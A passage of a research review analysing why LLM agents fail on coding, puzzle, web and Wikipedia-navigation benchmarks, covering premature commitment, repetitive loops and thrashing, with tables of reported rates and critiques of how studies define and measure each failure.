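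One study defines premature commitment more precisely than most, as committing to a provably wrong configuration and persisting with it for at least three steps. It used GPT-5-mini to check the reasoning of DeepSeek V3.2 for this and other errors, and found premature commitment in 32% of 455 failed attempts. Repeated reasoning, in which the model repeats nearly the same moves from the same position, was about as common, at 33%.

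To find out which errors do harm, Maniparambil and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3.2 about the first 15% of a solution and asked it to finish. In some conditions they altered this beginning. For premature commitment, they replaced it with moves that were wrong from the start but did not yet break any obvious rule. For repeated reasoning, they inserted two detours in which the solver tries a wrong path and then backs out. They tested each condition on 300 puzzles of each kind.

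| Beginning of the solution | Bridges solved | Undead solved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66.2% | 44.7% |
| Wrong from the first move | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| Correct, with two detours | 62.2% | 39.0% |
| Correct, with random filler of similar length | 65.7% | 35.7% |

The two errors were equally common in failed attempts. When the researchers introduced them, the wrong commitment at the start lowered performance on Bridges by 20.8 percentage points, while the detours had no statistically significant effect on either puzzle.

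On Undead, the wrong beginning lowered the success rate by 11.3 points, but random filler lowered it by 9.0, so much of the loss may come from disruption of any kind. The effect of the wrong beginning is much more convincing on Bridges, because the filler made almost no difference there.

The effect of a wrong beginning also depended on difficulty. On easy Bridges puzzles, the model did as well from a wrong beginning as from a correct one (93.9% against 91.7%). On medium puzzles, a wrong beginning lowered its success rate from 82% to 43%, and on hard ones from 32% to 8%. When a puzzle is small, the model can notice a mistake and start over, so committing early is harmless, as it was for the developers who fixed simple bugs within seconds.

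The comparison between the wrong beginning and the detours supports only limited conclusions. After the detours, the model is back in a correct position and has only used up some text, whereas the wrong beginning leaves it in a bad position. The experiment therefore shows that going round in circles twice does little harm, but it doesn't show that doing so until the budget runs out is harmless. The model also didn't choose the wrong beginning itself, and it may rely more, or less, on a partial solution that someone else supplied than on its own. All of these results come from a single model.

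### Commitments in research agents

An agent that searches the web and writes a report has no code to edit, so commitment takes a different form. Abaskohi and colleagues say a research agent commits when it accepts a claim, favours a hypothesis, rejects an alternative or drafts a conclusion. They call an accepted commitment premature if evidence the agent collects later in the same run invalidates it.

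They make this precise by giving each claim a degree of belief between 0 and 1:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + S - C)}}$$

Here $S$ is the total strength of the supporting evidence, $C$ that of the contradicting evidence, and $\beta_0$ a starting value. The strength of a piece of evidence is its source's reliability multiplied by its weight, which is how strongly it bears on the claim. Suppose $\beta_0$ is 0 and an agent accepts a claim because of one source with reliability 0.8 and weight 0.75. Then $S$ is 0.6 and the belief is 0.65. Later the agent finds a contradicting source with reliability 0.95 and weight 0.9, so $C$ is 0.855 and the belief falls to 0.44. Because the new source is strong enough and the belief is now below 0.5, the commitment counts as premature.

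With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 31.7% of accepted commitments were premature. Abaskohi and colleagues then ranked five alternative starting beliefs by plausibility and had the agent begin with either the most or the least plausible. The share of premature commitments was 24.0% with the most plausible belief and 46.4% with the least plausible, which also led to reports with fewer of the expected findings. A bad first idea evidently affects the rest of the investigation. However, the starting belief could harm the report in other ways, such as by causing poor searches, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the commitments. Abaskohi and colleagues mainly aimed to build a system that blocks or reverses premature commitments.

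Their definition is clear enough to compute, but it can misclassify both good and bad behaviour. If a researcher accepts a reasonable claim, then finds surprising evidence and changes course, the commitment counts as premature even though the researcher did nothing wrong. An agent that accepts a claim and then stops looking is the most extreme case of settling too early, yet its commitment counts as sound because the agent never collects the evidence against the claim. The rate of 31.7% is therefore best read as the share of commitments that the agent's own later research overturned.

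### Differences between models and tasks

In many of the failed runs in these studies, the agent carried out a clear plan and submitted the result, which makes it hard to argue that agents typically fail because they never commit. The studies also don't establish that agents typically fail by committing too early. Premature commitment accounts for about a third of failures in the puzzles and at most 38.5% on the command line, and many of the remaining failures are unrelated to when the agent settled.

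One possible defense of the missing-commitment claim is that the two failures occur in different models. The evidence comes from *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026), which ran four models five times on each of the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all with the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. The table gives each model's number of failed runs, the share that ended without a patch, and the share from tasks where the model submitted a patch in all five runs and failed every time.

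| Model | Failed runs (of 250) | Ended without a patch | Five patches, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87 | 9% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 139 | 0% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 205 | 1% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 125 | 61% | 16% |

GPT-5 submitted a solution in every run, after only 10.5 steps on average, and was wrong more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro took 78.5 steps on average, and most of its failed runs ended with nothing to submit. On a matplotlib bug that GPT-5 and Claude solved every time, Gemini used all 250 steps in each of its five runs and kept reading the same code without editing it. Gemini seems to fail mostly by never committing and GPT-5 by committing too early, so studying either model alone could give the wrong idea of why agents fail. Because the tasks and the scaffold were the same, the difference must come from the models, or from how well each one works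 with that scaffold.

Submitting a patch is only a rough sign of commitment, since an agent can try one thing after another for thirty steps and then submit whatever it has. Mehta argues that the wrong patches reflect a fixed misreading, because an agent's five patches for the same task resemble each other far more than patches for different tasks do. This is weak evidence, since patches for the same task usually change the same code. The text overlap among GPT-5's patches was 0.27 on the tasks where it always failed and 0.29 over all 50 tasks. If the two figures use the same measure, as they seem to, its consistently wrong patches were no more alike than its patches in general.

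Individual cases are more persuasive. In astropy-13236, the library converts a certain kind of array without telling the user, and the developers removed the conversion. Claude and GPT-5 both settled on reading the task as a request to keep the conversion and add a warning. Claude took 30 to 50 steps per run and GPT-5 only 7, and all ten runs failed.

Mehta also tested whether agents would drop a plan that had become pointless. He fixed the bug in advance by applying the reference patch, then gave the agent the original bug report. The right response was to change nothing. Each model still edited the correct code in 60–90% of its 50 runs, and only GPT-5 often left it alone, in 40% of runs. This looks like commitment to the idea that a bug exists, although the agents' instructions implied that there was one, and some agents may never have run the check that would have shown otherwise.

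The kind of failure also varies with the model's strength and the task. Fan and colleagues had a language model judge where each failed SWE-bench Verified run first went wrong. In more than half of the smallest Nemotron-3 model's failures, the agent never found the right file. In most failures of the largest Nemotron-3 model and of Mistral Medium 3.5, the agent reached the right lines but wrote the wrong repair. On Maniparambil and colleagues' path-routing puzzles, DeepSeek V3.2 committed prematurely in 14% of its attempts at easy puzzles and 48% of its attempts at hard ones, where an early wrong path blocks later ones.

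Both failures can occur in the same run. In 24% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent mostly tried to repair the wrong problem after lock-in, for a median of 21 steps. In another 15%, it kept repeating essentially the same approach. Someone who saw only the second half of such a run would see an agent going in circles, but the cause may be that it settled on the wrong explanation at step 7 and never questioned it.

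## Loops: repeating an action or returning to a state

In 15% of the failures that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent kept trying the same thing. This may be the clearest case of a missing commitment, depending on what counts as a loop and why the agent repeats itself.

### When repetition is a loop

An agent can repeat an action, such as running a test, or return to a state, such as a web page it has already visited. Neither is a problem in itself. When an agent reruns a test after an edit, it repeats the action on changed code and finds out whether the edit worked. When it undoes a failed repair, it returns the code to an earlier state, but it now knows one repair that doesn't work.

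Repetition becomes a loop when the agent returns to an earlier state, repeats what it did there, and has no reason to expect a different result. The last condition takes judgement because repeating an action is sometimes sensible, for example when resending a request to a server that was busy.

Researchers who count loops automatically have to replace that judgement with a rule, and their rules differ a lot. Liu and colleagues' Loop Count goes up every time an agent repeats an earlier action, so it includes tests that the agent reruns after an edit. They note that a high count may mean the agent is stuck or is solving a complex problem gradually.

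*TIDE* (2026), which measures how agents improve during a run, has a much stricter rule. It defines a cycle as a series of actions that brings the environment back to an earlier state without passing through any other state twice. A single action that changes nothing is also a cycle. A cycle becomes a loop only when the agent immediately goes through the same cycle again, with the same actions. The Loop Ratio is then

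$$\text{LR} = \frac{\text{number of actions in loops}}{\text{number of actions in the run}}$$

Suppose an agent on a grid takes two steps to reach a square, then moves right, up, left and down, and ends up back on that square. It then repeats those four moves, for ten actions in total. The first circuit is a cycle but not a loop, because the agent might have learned something from it. The second circuit is a loop of four actions, so the Loop Ratio is 4/10, or 0.4. If the agent had moved on after the first circuit, its Loop Ratio would be 0.

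The ratio would also be 0 if the agent had gone round the second time in the opposite direction, even though it would have made no more progress. In text-based environments, *TIDE* compares states and actions by exact match, so it misses a loop if a command changes even trivially. The Loop Ratio rarely counts useful repetition by mistake, but it misses a lot of useless repetition.

### How much agents loop

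*TIDE* reports Loop Ratios for 17 models in five environments. The table shows each model's Loop Ratio and success rate in two of these environments. In FrozenLake, the agent must cross a grid without falling into a hole. In WebShop, it must find and buy a product that fits a description.

| Model | FrozenLake: actions in loops | FrozenLake: solved | WebShop: actions in loops | WebShop: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
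| Mistral-7B | 63.3% | 6.0% | 17.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4% | 12.0% | 2.1% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0% | 59.0% | 36.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 37.7% | 61.0% | 5.7% | 20.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.7% | 99.0% | 9.2% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 43.2% |

Some of the small models loop often, while the two strongest models in the table hardly loop at all. But how much a model loops is only loosely related to how often it fails. In FrozenLake, Llama 3.1 8B looped far less than Qwen3-4B but solved far fewer puzzles. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed more than half of the WebShop tasks with almost no loops, so strict loops can't explain those failures.

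In most of the cases in *TIDE*, larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family. In WebShop, for example, looping fell from 36.7% for the smaller Qwen3 model to 5.7% for the larger one. *TIDE* concludes that this pattern is consistent, but in FrozenLake the larger Qwen3 model looped slightly more than the smaller one, and so did the larger of two Llama models.

The same model can also loop much more in one environment than in another. gpt-oss-120b almost never looped in the three puzzle environments, where an agent can work out the solution in advance. In WebShop and a simulated household, where it had to act to find things out, more than 9% of its actions were in loops. In recordings of agents operating desktop software, loops made up 1.4% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's actions on OSWorld, a benchmark that runs mainly on Linux, and 21.6% on a similar benchmark for Windows.

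### Whether agents escape

The Loop Ratio doesn't show whether an agent gets out of a loop and finishes the task. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a game in which a player tries to reach one Wikipedia page from another by following links. The model has 30 steps, and at each one it sees the current page's title, up to 50 links, the target and a list of the pages it has visited. The shortest route takes 3 or 4 links on easy tasks, 5 or 6 on medium tasks, and 7 or 8 on hard tasks.

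Ziomek and colleagues count a game as containing a loop if the model visits any page more than once. They define the recovery rate as the share of those games that the model still wins.

| Model and difficulty | Games with a loop | Won despite the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, easy | 13% | 62% |
| Kimi K2, medium | 73% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, medium | 73% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, hard | 86% | 10% |
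| Claude Opus 4.5, hard | 92% | 12% |

The main text gives Opus 4.5's recovery rate on hard tasks as 1%, but the appendix gives 12%. The appendix must be right, because at a 1% recovery rate the model could have won at most 9% of the hard games, and it won 18%.

In the table, Kimi K2 and Llama revisited pages equally often, but Kimi K2 won nearly twice as many of the games in which it did so, a difference that a count of loops alone would not show.

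Ziomek and colleagues also found that models with more loops won fewer games, with a slope of −1.02. They take this as strong evidence that agents fail because they don't replan. I think much of the correlation follows from the rules of the game. A losing model always plays all 30 steps, so it has many chances to revisit a page, whereas Gemini 3 won its easy games in a little over four steps on average. If nearly every lost game contained a revisit and almost no won game did, the slope would be about −1 whatever caused the losses. Some revisits are also good play, such as going back to a page with many links after a dead end.

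Repeated visits to one page are better evidence that a model is stuck. On hard tasks, GPT-5 Nano visited its most-visited page an average of 7.1 times per game, and Kimi K2 6.2 times. A model that was only backing out of dead ends would rarely return to the same page that often.

The same difficulty affects *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026), in which OpenAI's o1 controlled a robot arm that tried to open a lockbox. The box has four moving parts, each with two positions, and the model has to discover how some parts block others. Zenkri and Brock then ran 210 simulated trials, limited to 20 moves each, with GPT-4o, an older model. They counted a loop whenever the same series of three or more moves appeared at least twice in a trial.

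About 80% of the simulated trials with accurate feedback contained a loop, and GPT-4o opened the box in only 23.3% of them. Across the experiment, loops and success were negatively correlated (−0.69). But by my estimate, an agent that picked at random from the four possible moves would repeat a series of three in roughly three-quarters of full 20-move trials. Successful trials also end early, which leaves less room for a repeat.

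In the same experiment, Zenkri and Brock sometimes told GPT-4o the opposite of what its last move had done. Surprisingly, its success rate was highest when 40% of the reports were false. It succeeded about 2.85 times as often as with accurate reports, and loops were about 26% less common. A report that is wrong 40% of the time carries almost no information, so GPT-4o must have been using accurate reports badly. Zenkri and Brock suggest that a failed move leaves the state unchanged, so the model makes the same choice again, and that a false report breaks this pattern. This is plausible, but there may also have been fewer loops because more trials ended early in success.

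### Loops in coding agents

In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,500 coding-agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. The runs used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 in Codex, and both models and GLM-5 in OpenCode. Their system, TraceProbe, uses fixed rules to look for named patterns. They describe the "search loop" as the most stable clue to failure.

TraceProbe defines a search loop as ten or more searches or file reads in a row without an edit or a test. The agent doesn't have to repeat anything, so reading ten different files to understand a bug counts as a search loop, though most people would call that exploration. Two of TraceProbe's other patterns come closer to real repetition.

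| Pattern | Resolved runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Search loop: ten or more searches or reads in a row | 41.1% | 56.1% |
| Reading one file at least three times within ten actions, without editing it in between | 34.0% | 44.7% |
| Making the same search at least twice within ten actions | 9.6% | 11.4% |

The pattern that requires an exact repeat of a search is almost as common in successful runs as in failed ones. On the Python tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the harder benchmark, it was slightly more common in successful runs.

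Search loops stayed more common in failed runs on both benchmarks. They also appeared more often on harder tasks, rising from 34.2% of runs on the easiest SWE-bench Verified tasks to 67.6% on the hardest. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may explain part of the gap between failed and resolved runs. Based on their counts, about 66% of runs with a search loop still succeeded, compared with 78% of runs without one.

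Repetition is much more extreme in some runs by weaker models. Liu and colleagues found one run in which Devstral-Small in SWE-agent tried 183 times to replace text in `utils.py`. Every attempt failed, and the run ended when it reached its $2 cost limit. Replacement commands often fail because the text the agent wants to replace doesn't match the file exactly, for instance in its formatting. The scaffold then rejects the edit and leaves the file unchanged.

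This run shows how much the Loop Ratio depends on exact matches. If the agent had sent the same command 183 times, 182 of those actions would count as loops, but none would if it had changed one space each time.

The other case is GPT-4's run on django-15863, which had 28 syntax errors in 36 actions. The bug made Django's `floatformat` function lose precision on some decimal numbers, and the developers fixed it by changing one line. Mehtiyev and Assunção report that only three agents in their collection failed this task. The fix was evidently not hard to find, but GPT-4 kept writing edits that weren't valid Python.

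### Stuck on a plan or without one

According to the missing-commitment claim, agents loop because they never settle on anything. Some of the best-documented loops show the opposite.

In one of the Wikipedia games, Gemini 3 had to reach the page for Rojhuwas, a village in the Bawal area of India's Rewari district. It got close within seven steps, but for most of the remaining 23 it alternated between the pages for Bawal and Rewari. Its stated reason for switching was that the other page would probably list the village. It kept using this reason after finding that neither page had the link, which fits the definition of premature commitment.

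In another game, Gemini 3 was looking for the Ionides, a family of art collectors in London. At step 9 it was on the page for the Parthenon and chose Athens, because that page would mention the British Museum. At step 15 it was back on the Parthenon page and chose Athens again for the same reason. On its third visit, at step 26, it wrote that it had been going in circles around Athens and chose Ephesus instead. It won the game within the 30 steps.

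Agents that noticed they were in a loop usually failed to break out of it. Ziomek and colleagues read 18 games each by Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 and found loops in about two-thirds of them. In nearly all of the games with loops, the models wrote that they had already visited the page, but many still went back and forth until they ran out of steps. An agent's statement that it is stuck is therefore weak evidence that it will try something else.

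Action probabilities also suggest that looping agents are sure of their choices. *TIDE* found that the entropy of the models' choices was lower inside loops than outside, meaning that the models put most of their probability on one action. *TIDE* attributes most loops to overconfidence, but looping may also cause some of that confidence, because repeating an action can make a model more likely to choose it again.

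Other loops come from a lack of ability. GPT-4 and Devstral-Small had each picked a file and kept trying to change it, but couldn't write an edit that worked. Agents that operate desktop software have a similar problem with the mouse. In most of the agents *TIDE* analysed, about half of the actions in loops were clicks. *TIDE* suggests that the agents often failed to locate the right spot on the screen, which a firmer plan wouldn't fix.

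In Mehta's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro read the same code for 250 steps without editing anything, which is still the closest match to the missing-commitment claim. Counting loops can't distinguish such a run from the Rojhuwas game, so a researcher has to compare the reasons the agent gives each time it repeats itself. An agent that gives the same reason each time is probably sticking to a plan, while one that keeps changing its reasons or gives none may not have a plan.

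### Why models repeat themselves

One proposed cause is that each repetition makes another more likely. A language model predicts the next word from the text so far, and a text that has already repeated itself several times seems likely to do so again. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) tested this by repeating a sentence by hand in a model's input and measuring the probability of another repetition. It also examined sentences that a model had begun to repeat on its own. In one of these, the probability of the word "located" rose with almost every repetition.

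An agent that repeats a failed edit and gets the same error message each time fills its input with near-copies of one exchange. The same effect could therefore explain why Devstral-Small's loop continued for 183 attempts, although it can't explain why a loop starts.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, looked for the start in how models learn. Suppose that at some point in a problem, the examples in a model's training data take the correct next step with probability $1-p$. With probability $p$, they take an easy step instead, such as restating a known fact. There are $n$ different steps that could be correct, depending on the situation. If the model can't tell these situations apart, it fits the examples best by giving the easy step probability $p$ and each of the others

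$$\frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the model gives the easy step a probability of 0.3 and each of the five others 0.14. A model that always picks the most probable step will therefore take the easy one, although the correct one comes next 70% of the time in the examples. If the easy step leads back to the same point, the model will keep taking it. Pipis and colleagues trained small models on an artificial puzzle with five branches and a 30% chance of returning to the start, and the models looped.

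This is called "risk aversion", although the model isn't weighing risks. Its probability for a hard step is spread over several candidates, while its probability for the easy step is concentrated on one.

Their second mechanism can cause loops even when no step is hard to learn. If several steps are equally good, small errors in training make a model slightly prefer one of them. When it reaches a similar point later, the same preference leads it to the same choice. In one case, a small model had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again, and repeated the mistake several times.

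That also describes Gemini 3's two identical decisions on the Parthenon page. The prompt for each step of the Wikipedia game includes the list of visited pages but not the model's earlier reasoning. So at step 15, Gemini 3 arrived at the same argument again because it was in nearly the same situation, not because it was copying its old argument.

Pipis and colleagues also measured loops in real reasoning models on AIME problems. They counted an answer as looping if the same sequence of 30 or more tokens appeared at least 20 times. They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. At temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable word, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output looped in 76% of its answers, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained the same way looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, compared with 4%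 for QwQ-32B, the model whose output it learned from. In a single test, QwQ-32B continued one of OpenThinker3's texts from just before the loop began and didn't get stuck, so the text up to that point hadn't forced the loop.

These loops largely disappeared at higher temperatures, although the smaller models still wrote much longer answers than they needed to. The results carry over to agents only to a limited extent, since *TIDE* ran its models at a temperature of 0.7 and still found many loops. One likely reason is that when an agent's action fails and changes nothing, the agent gets the same observation again, which can keep it stuck. A model that only writes text gets no such observation.

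A third proposed cause is that long histories confuse agents. *TIDE* tested this by showing the models only the task and the current observation. In the household environment, their scores fell almost to zero because they could no longer remember where things were. In FrozenLake, where the current grid shows everything an agent needs, most models did about as well as before and a few did better. Phi-4-reasoning improved the most, but it had spent only 1.4% of its FrozenLake actions in loops, so the history must have harmed it in some other way. Models can also loop without a long history. In the Wikipedia games, they got stuck within 30 steps with only a list of page titles to remember.

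### Stronger models and harder tasks

Better models loop less on the same tasks. The strongest models in *TIDE*'s comparison hardly looped, and Gemini 3 revisited a page in only 13% of easy Wikipedia games.

Looping returns when tasks get harder. On hard Wikipedia tasks, nearly all the models that Ziomek and colleagues tested revisited pages in more than 80% of games. Pipis and colleagues found that OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest AIME problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest. They suggest that any model, however large, may loop if the problem is hard enough.

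How much a model loops therefore seems to depend on how hard the task is for that model. This would explain why older studies of SWE-bench Verified describe so much repetition, and why exact repeats are so uninformative about Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the same tasks. It also means a low rate of looping on an easy benchmark poorly predicts how an agent will behave on tasks near the limit of its ability.

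### Loops that the program causes

Sometimes the software around the model causes the repetition. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects on GitHub for places where a program could call a model or a tool repeatedly with no effective limit. Their search flagged 74 places, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects (less than 1% of the total), though the search missed at least seven other cases.

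In one project, the program asks a model for a plan. If the answer is in the wrong format, the program discards the error and asks again, with no limit on attempts. In an assistant published by NVIDIA, the program responds to an empty answer by adding the message "Respond with a real output." and calling the model again. If the model keeps returning nothing, the conversation grows with each attempt and the program never stops.

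Hou and colleagues found the 68 possible loops by reading code, so it isn't known how often they occur. None had an effective limit on repetition. Several could stop in another way, but only if the model gave a suitable answer. In 17 cases the program retried after an error, in 16 it kept carrying out the model's requests for tools, and in 14 several agents could go on talking to each other.

In a trajectory, the NVIDIA loop would look like a stuck model, but the model never decided to try again. Before counting such a run as a failure to commit, a researcher has to check whether the model or the program started each new attempt. Benchmarks usually limit steps or cost, so this kind of fault would end there as an ordinary failed run that used up its budget.

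## Thrashing: changing work without keeping it

An agent thrashes when it does something different at every step but makes no progress. It writes one repair, replaces it with another, moves to a different function, and submits little or none of this work. Thrashing differs from a loop, where the agent repeats the same actions, and from ordinary revision, where each change builds on the one before.

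### Discarding work for a reason

An agent that tries three designs and keeps the third is hard to classify. To speed up a slow web page, for example, an agent might store the results of a database query for reuse, remove that code, add an index, remove that too, and finally rewrite the query. It was searching sensibly if it timed the page after each change and dropped the designs that didn't help, like the solver who tried R = 9 in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT and then switched to 7. But if it dropped the first two designs without measuring anything, it was thrashing, even though it happened to keep the third.

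The difference is whether the agent had a reason to discard its work, which a list of edits doesn't show. Even whether an edit survived can be unclear. Shu and colleagues' system TraceProbe labels an edit "reverted" when a later edit to the same file overwrites it. In the invented run with the export function, TraceProbe would probably count the agent's first edit as reverted, even though the second edit only improved it.

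Keeping everything isn't a good sign either. An agent that left all three designs in the code wouldn't appear to thrash, but its patch would be worse. *TRIM* (2026) calls such remains of earlier attempts "CodeSlop". They are hard to spot once the patch passes its tests.

### Finding the stage where a run failed

The most detailed evidence on thrashing comes from TrajEval, the method Kim and colleagues also used to measure how much agents over-explore. It compares the same 16,758 runs with the reference patch at three stages: search, read and edit. As before, $F^*$ stands for the files that the patch changes and $F_T$ for the files the agent viewed. $H^*$ stands for the functions that the patch changes, $H_T$ for those the agent saw and $H_E$ for those it edited. The recall at each stage is the share of the relevant files or functions that the agent reached:

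$$R_{\text{search}} = \frac{|F^* \cap F_T|}{|F^*|}, \qquad R_{\text{read}} = \frac{|H^* \cap H_T|}{|H^*|}, \qquad R_{\text{edit}} = \frac{|H^* \cap H_E|}{|H^*|}$$

TrajEval assigns a failed run to the first stage with a recall below 0.5. If recall is at least 0.5 in all three stages, the agent edited the right places but wrote the wrong code, which Kim and colleagues call an edit-quality failure.

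Suppose the reference patch changes the functions `load` and `parse` in one file and `save` in another. An agent opens both files, so its search recall is 1. It reads `load` and `parse` but edits only `load`, so its read recall is 2/3 and its edit recall is 1/3. If the run fails, TrajEval records that the agent read the right code and then edited the wrong part. If the agent had also edited `parse`, its edit recall would be 2/3 and the run would count as an edit-quality failure.

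The table shows where some of the models failed on SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent.

| Model | Search | Read | Wrong place edited | Right place, wrong code | Failed runs analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.7% | 4.3% | 20.9% | 68.1% | 163 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 13.4% | 66.8% | 187 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.7% | 9.4% | 27.3% | 37.6% | 362 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.1% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 45.5% | 253 |

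For the five most capable models, 60–69% of failures with SWE-agent and OpenHands were edit-quality failures. The cut-off of 0.5 is generous, because the average patch changes 2.1 functions and an agent that edits one of two meets it. But with a cut-off of 0.7, edit-quality failures still made up 53–59% of failures with SWE-agent.

The result varies with the scaffold and the benchmark. With LiveSWEAgent, a scaffold that offers only a command line, the share ranged from 33% to 68%. On PolyBench Verified, the benchmark in four programming languages, the share with SWE-agent was only 21% to 33%, because the agents more often failed to find or read the right code.

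These runs also may not have ended with a patch in the right place. Kim and colleagues define edit recall by the functions in the final patch, but their published algorithm collects every function the agent edited during the run. A run can therefore count as having edited the right functions even if the agent later undid all those edits.

### Coherence collapse

Of the 1,607 failed SWE-agent runs analysed on SWE-bench Verified, 914 were edit-quality failures. Kim and colleagues sorted these by how closely the agent's edits matched the reference patch and how many edits it attempted. They call it "coherence collapse" when the agent reaches the right code and then abandons or breaks its own progress. This happened in 363 runs, or 39.7% of the edit-quality failures and 22.6% of all the failures analysed.

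Coherence collapse has two forms. In the first, "confused thrashing", the agent makes several edits to the right file and keeps none, as GPT-5 did on the bug django-11848. Django treated every two-digit year below 70 as belonging to the 2000s, and the developers replaced this with a rule that depends on the current year. GPT-5 found the right file and replaced the year rule with code for extracting the month and day. It then undid that change and restructured how the code read the year. Two more edits failed because the text they targeted was no longer in the file. GPT-5 finally submitted a change to an unrelated file that deals with database migrations.

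In the second form, the agent writes something close to the reference patch and later spoils it. Qwen3-32B did this on django-15277, where Django added a length check to text fields that had no maximum length. At step 34, the model wrote exactly the same fix as the developers. Fourteen steps later it made the fix again, but replaced a larger block of code and accidentally deleted a line the field needed. Its final patch contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

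Kim and colleagues put 97 runs in this second group. In 5 of them, an intermediate edit was identical to the reference patch apart from spacing. All five edits passed the benchmark's tests when the researchers ran them, so saving them would have made the runs succeed. In another 25 runs the match was close, in 66 it was partial, and in one the edit was different.

Some of the partial matches may never have been working repairs. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, matplotlib-20859, the reference patch imports a more general type of figure and uses it in a check. GPT-5 made the import at step 48 and changed the check at step 70, but added an extra `.figure` that broke the patch. Kim and colleagues are wrong to argue that the import alone would have been enough, because the program would still have checked for the old type.

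### Several edits or one wrong idea

In the main text, Kim and colleagues define confused thrashing as at least three attempted edits to the right file, none of which survives. The rule they applied requires at least three attempts and little overlap with the reference patch, and doesn't check whether the edits survived. An agent that builds a wrong repair in three edits and submits all of it would therefore count as thrashing, but the same repair made in two edits would fall into another category.

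A threshold of three edits is low. In SWE-agent, GPT-5 attempted an average of 2.9 text replacements per run and Qwen3-Coder-480B attempted 5.5, counting successful runs and edits to any file. The threshold also seems to count attempts that change nothing. Only two of GPT-5's four edits to the year rule took effect, so that run reaches three only if failed attempts count. The label still seems right for that run, but other runs may have reached three because the agent couldn't get an edit accepted.

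The rule for spoiled edits has a similar gap. It requires a failed run to contain an edit that resembles the reference patch, but it doesn't require a later edit that spoiled it. Kim and colleagues analyze the time between the good edit and the bad one in 64 of the 97 runs. In some of the other 33, the agent may have written a nearly correct repair and not changed it afterwards.

One researcher chose the thresholds after reading 50 runs. When Kim and colleagues varied them slightly, the share of the 914 runs classed as coherence collapse ranged from 36% to 56%. A second researcher labelled 100 runs without seeing the rule's results, and these labels agreed with the rule's with a kappa of 0.80 on the broadest categories. In all ten disagreements, the researcher saw coherence collapse where the rule did not, so the rule may miss some cases as well as include false ones.

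The other large category is wrong logic, at 33.0% of the 914 runs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it has the same basic structure as coherence collapse, since in both the agent reaches the right place and writes incorrect code. The two categories differ mainly in the number of edits and how closely they resemble the reference patch. Wrong logic was slightly more common than coherence collapse for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. It was also more common on PolyBench Verified (33.9% against 32.3%), although Kim and colleagues call coherence collapse the largest category there.

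A run may well show both thrashing and lock-in. An agent that misunderstands a bug may be right to discard one repair after another, because each fails its test. The edits look like thrashing, but they all rest on the same wrong explanation, as in some of the locked-in runs that Zhao and colleagues studied.

### Longer runs

Thrashing might result from the growing length of a run. With every step, the model has more text to process and may lose track of what it has already done. Kim and colleagues tested this by dividing the 914 runs into quarters by number of steps.

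| | Shortest quarter | Longest quarter | Rank correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused thrashing | 10.5% | 52.9% | 0.34 |
| Near-correct edit spoiled | 10–11% | 10–11% | 0.001 |

Confused thrashing was five times as common in the longest runs, but this doesn't show that long context caused it. Writing and replacing several repairs takes many steps, so thrashing also makes runs longer, as Kim and colleagues point out. Their rule strengthens the link between thrashing and run length because it requires three attempted edits, which a very short run has little room for. The quarters also mix different models. Qwen3-32B took more steps than GPT-5 and had a higher rate of coherence collapse.

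The share of runs with a spoiled edit hardly changed with length. The damage came a median of six steps after the good edit, when the model had read relatively little new text. This kind of failure therefore does not require a long context. Kim and colleagues suggest that the agent is overconfident and refines a repair that was already good.

However, they measured how many failed runs contained a spoiled edit, not how likely an agent is to spoil a good edit. To measure that, they would also need to count the good edits that survived, most of which are in successful runs. Long context could still make spoiling more likely.

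Agents can also break their own work because they have too little context. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten recent models chains of requests to change the same program. For each model, in 37–55% of the first failures in a chain, the agent carried out the new request but broke something that had worked before. In 1,111 of the 1,251 places where this happened, the broken behaviour came from an earlier request in the same chain, which the agent had carried out in a conversation it could no longer see. One agent decided that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and redesigned a feature it had added several requests before. The agent didn't know it was undoing its own work, so this isn't thrashing, but it might look the same to someone who saw only the history of the code.

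### Reverted edits in other studies

Liu and colleagues looked for reversals without comparing the edits with a reference patch. They read a sample of the 4,000 runs labelled with Graphectory, defined nine patterns of inefficient behaviour and searched all the runs for them. One is edit reversion, in which the agent undoes an edit that the editor had accepted. It was more common in unresolved runs, though they didn't compare runs on equally difficult tasks.

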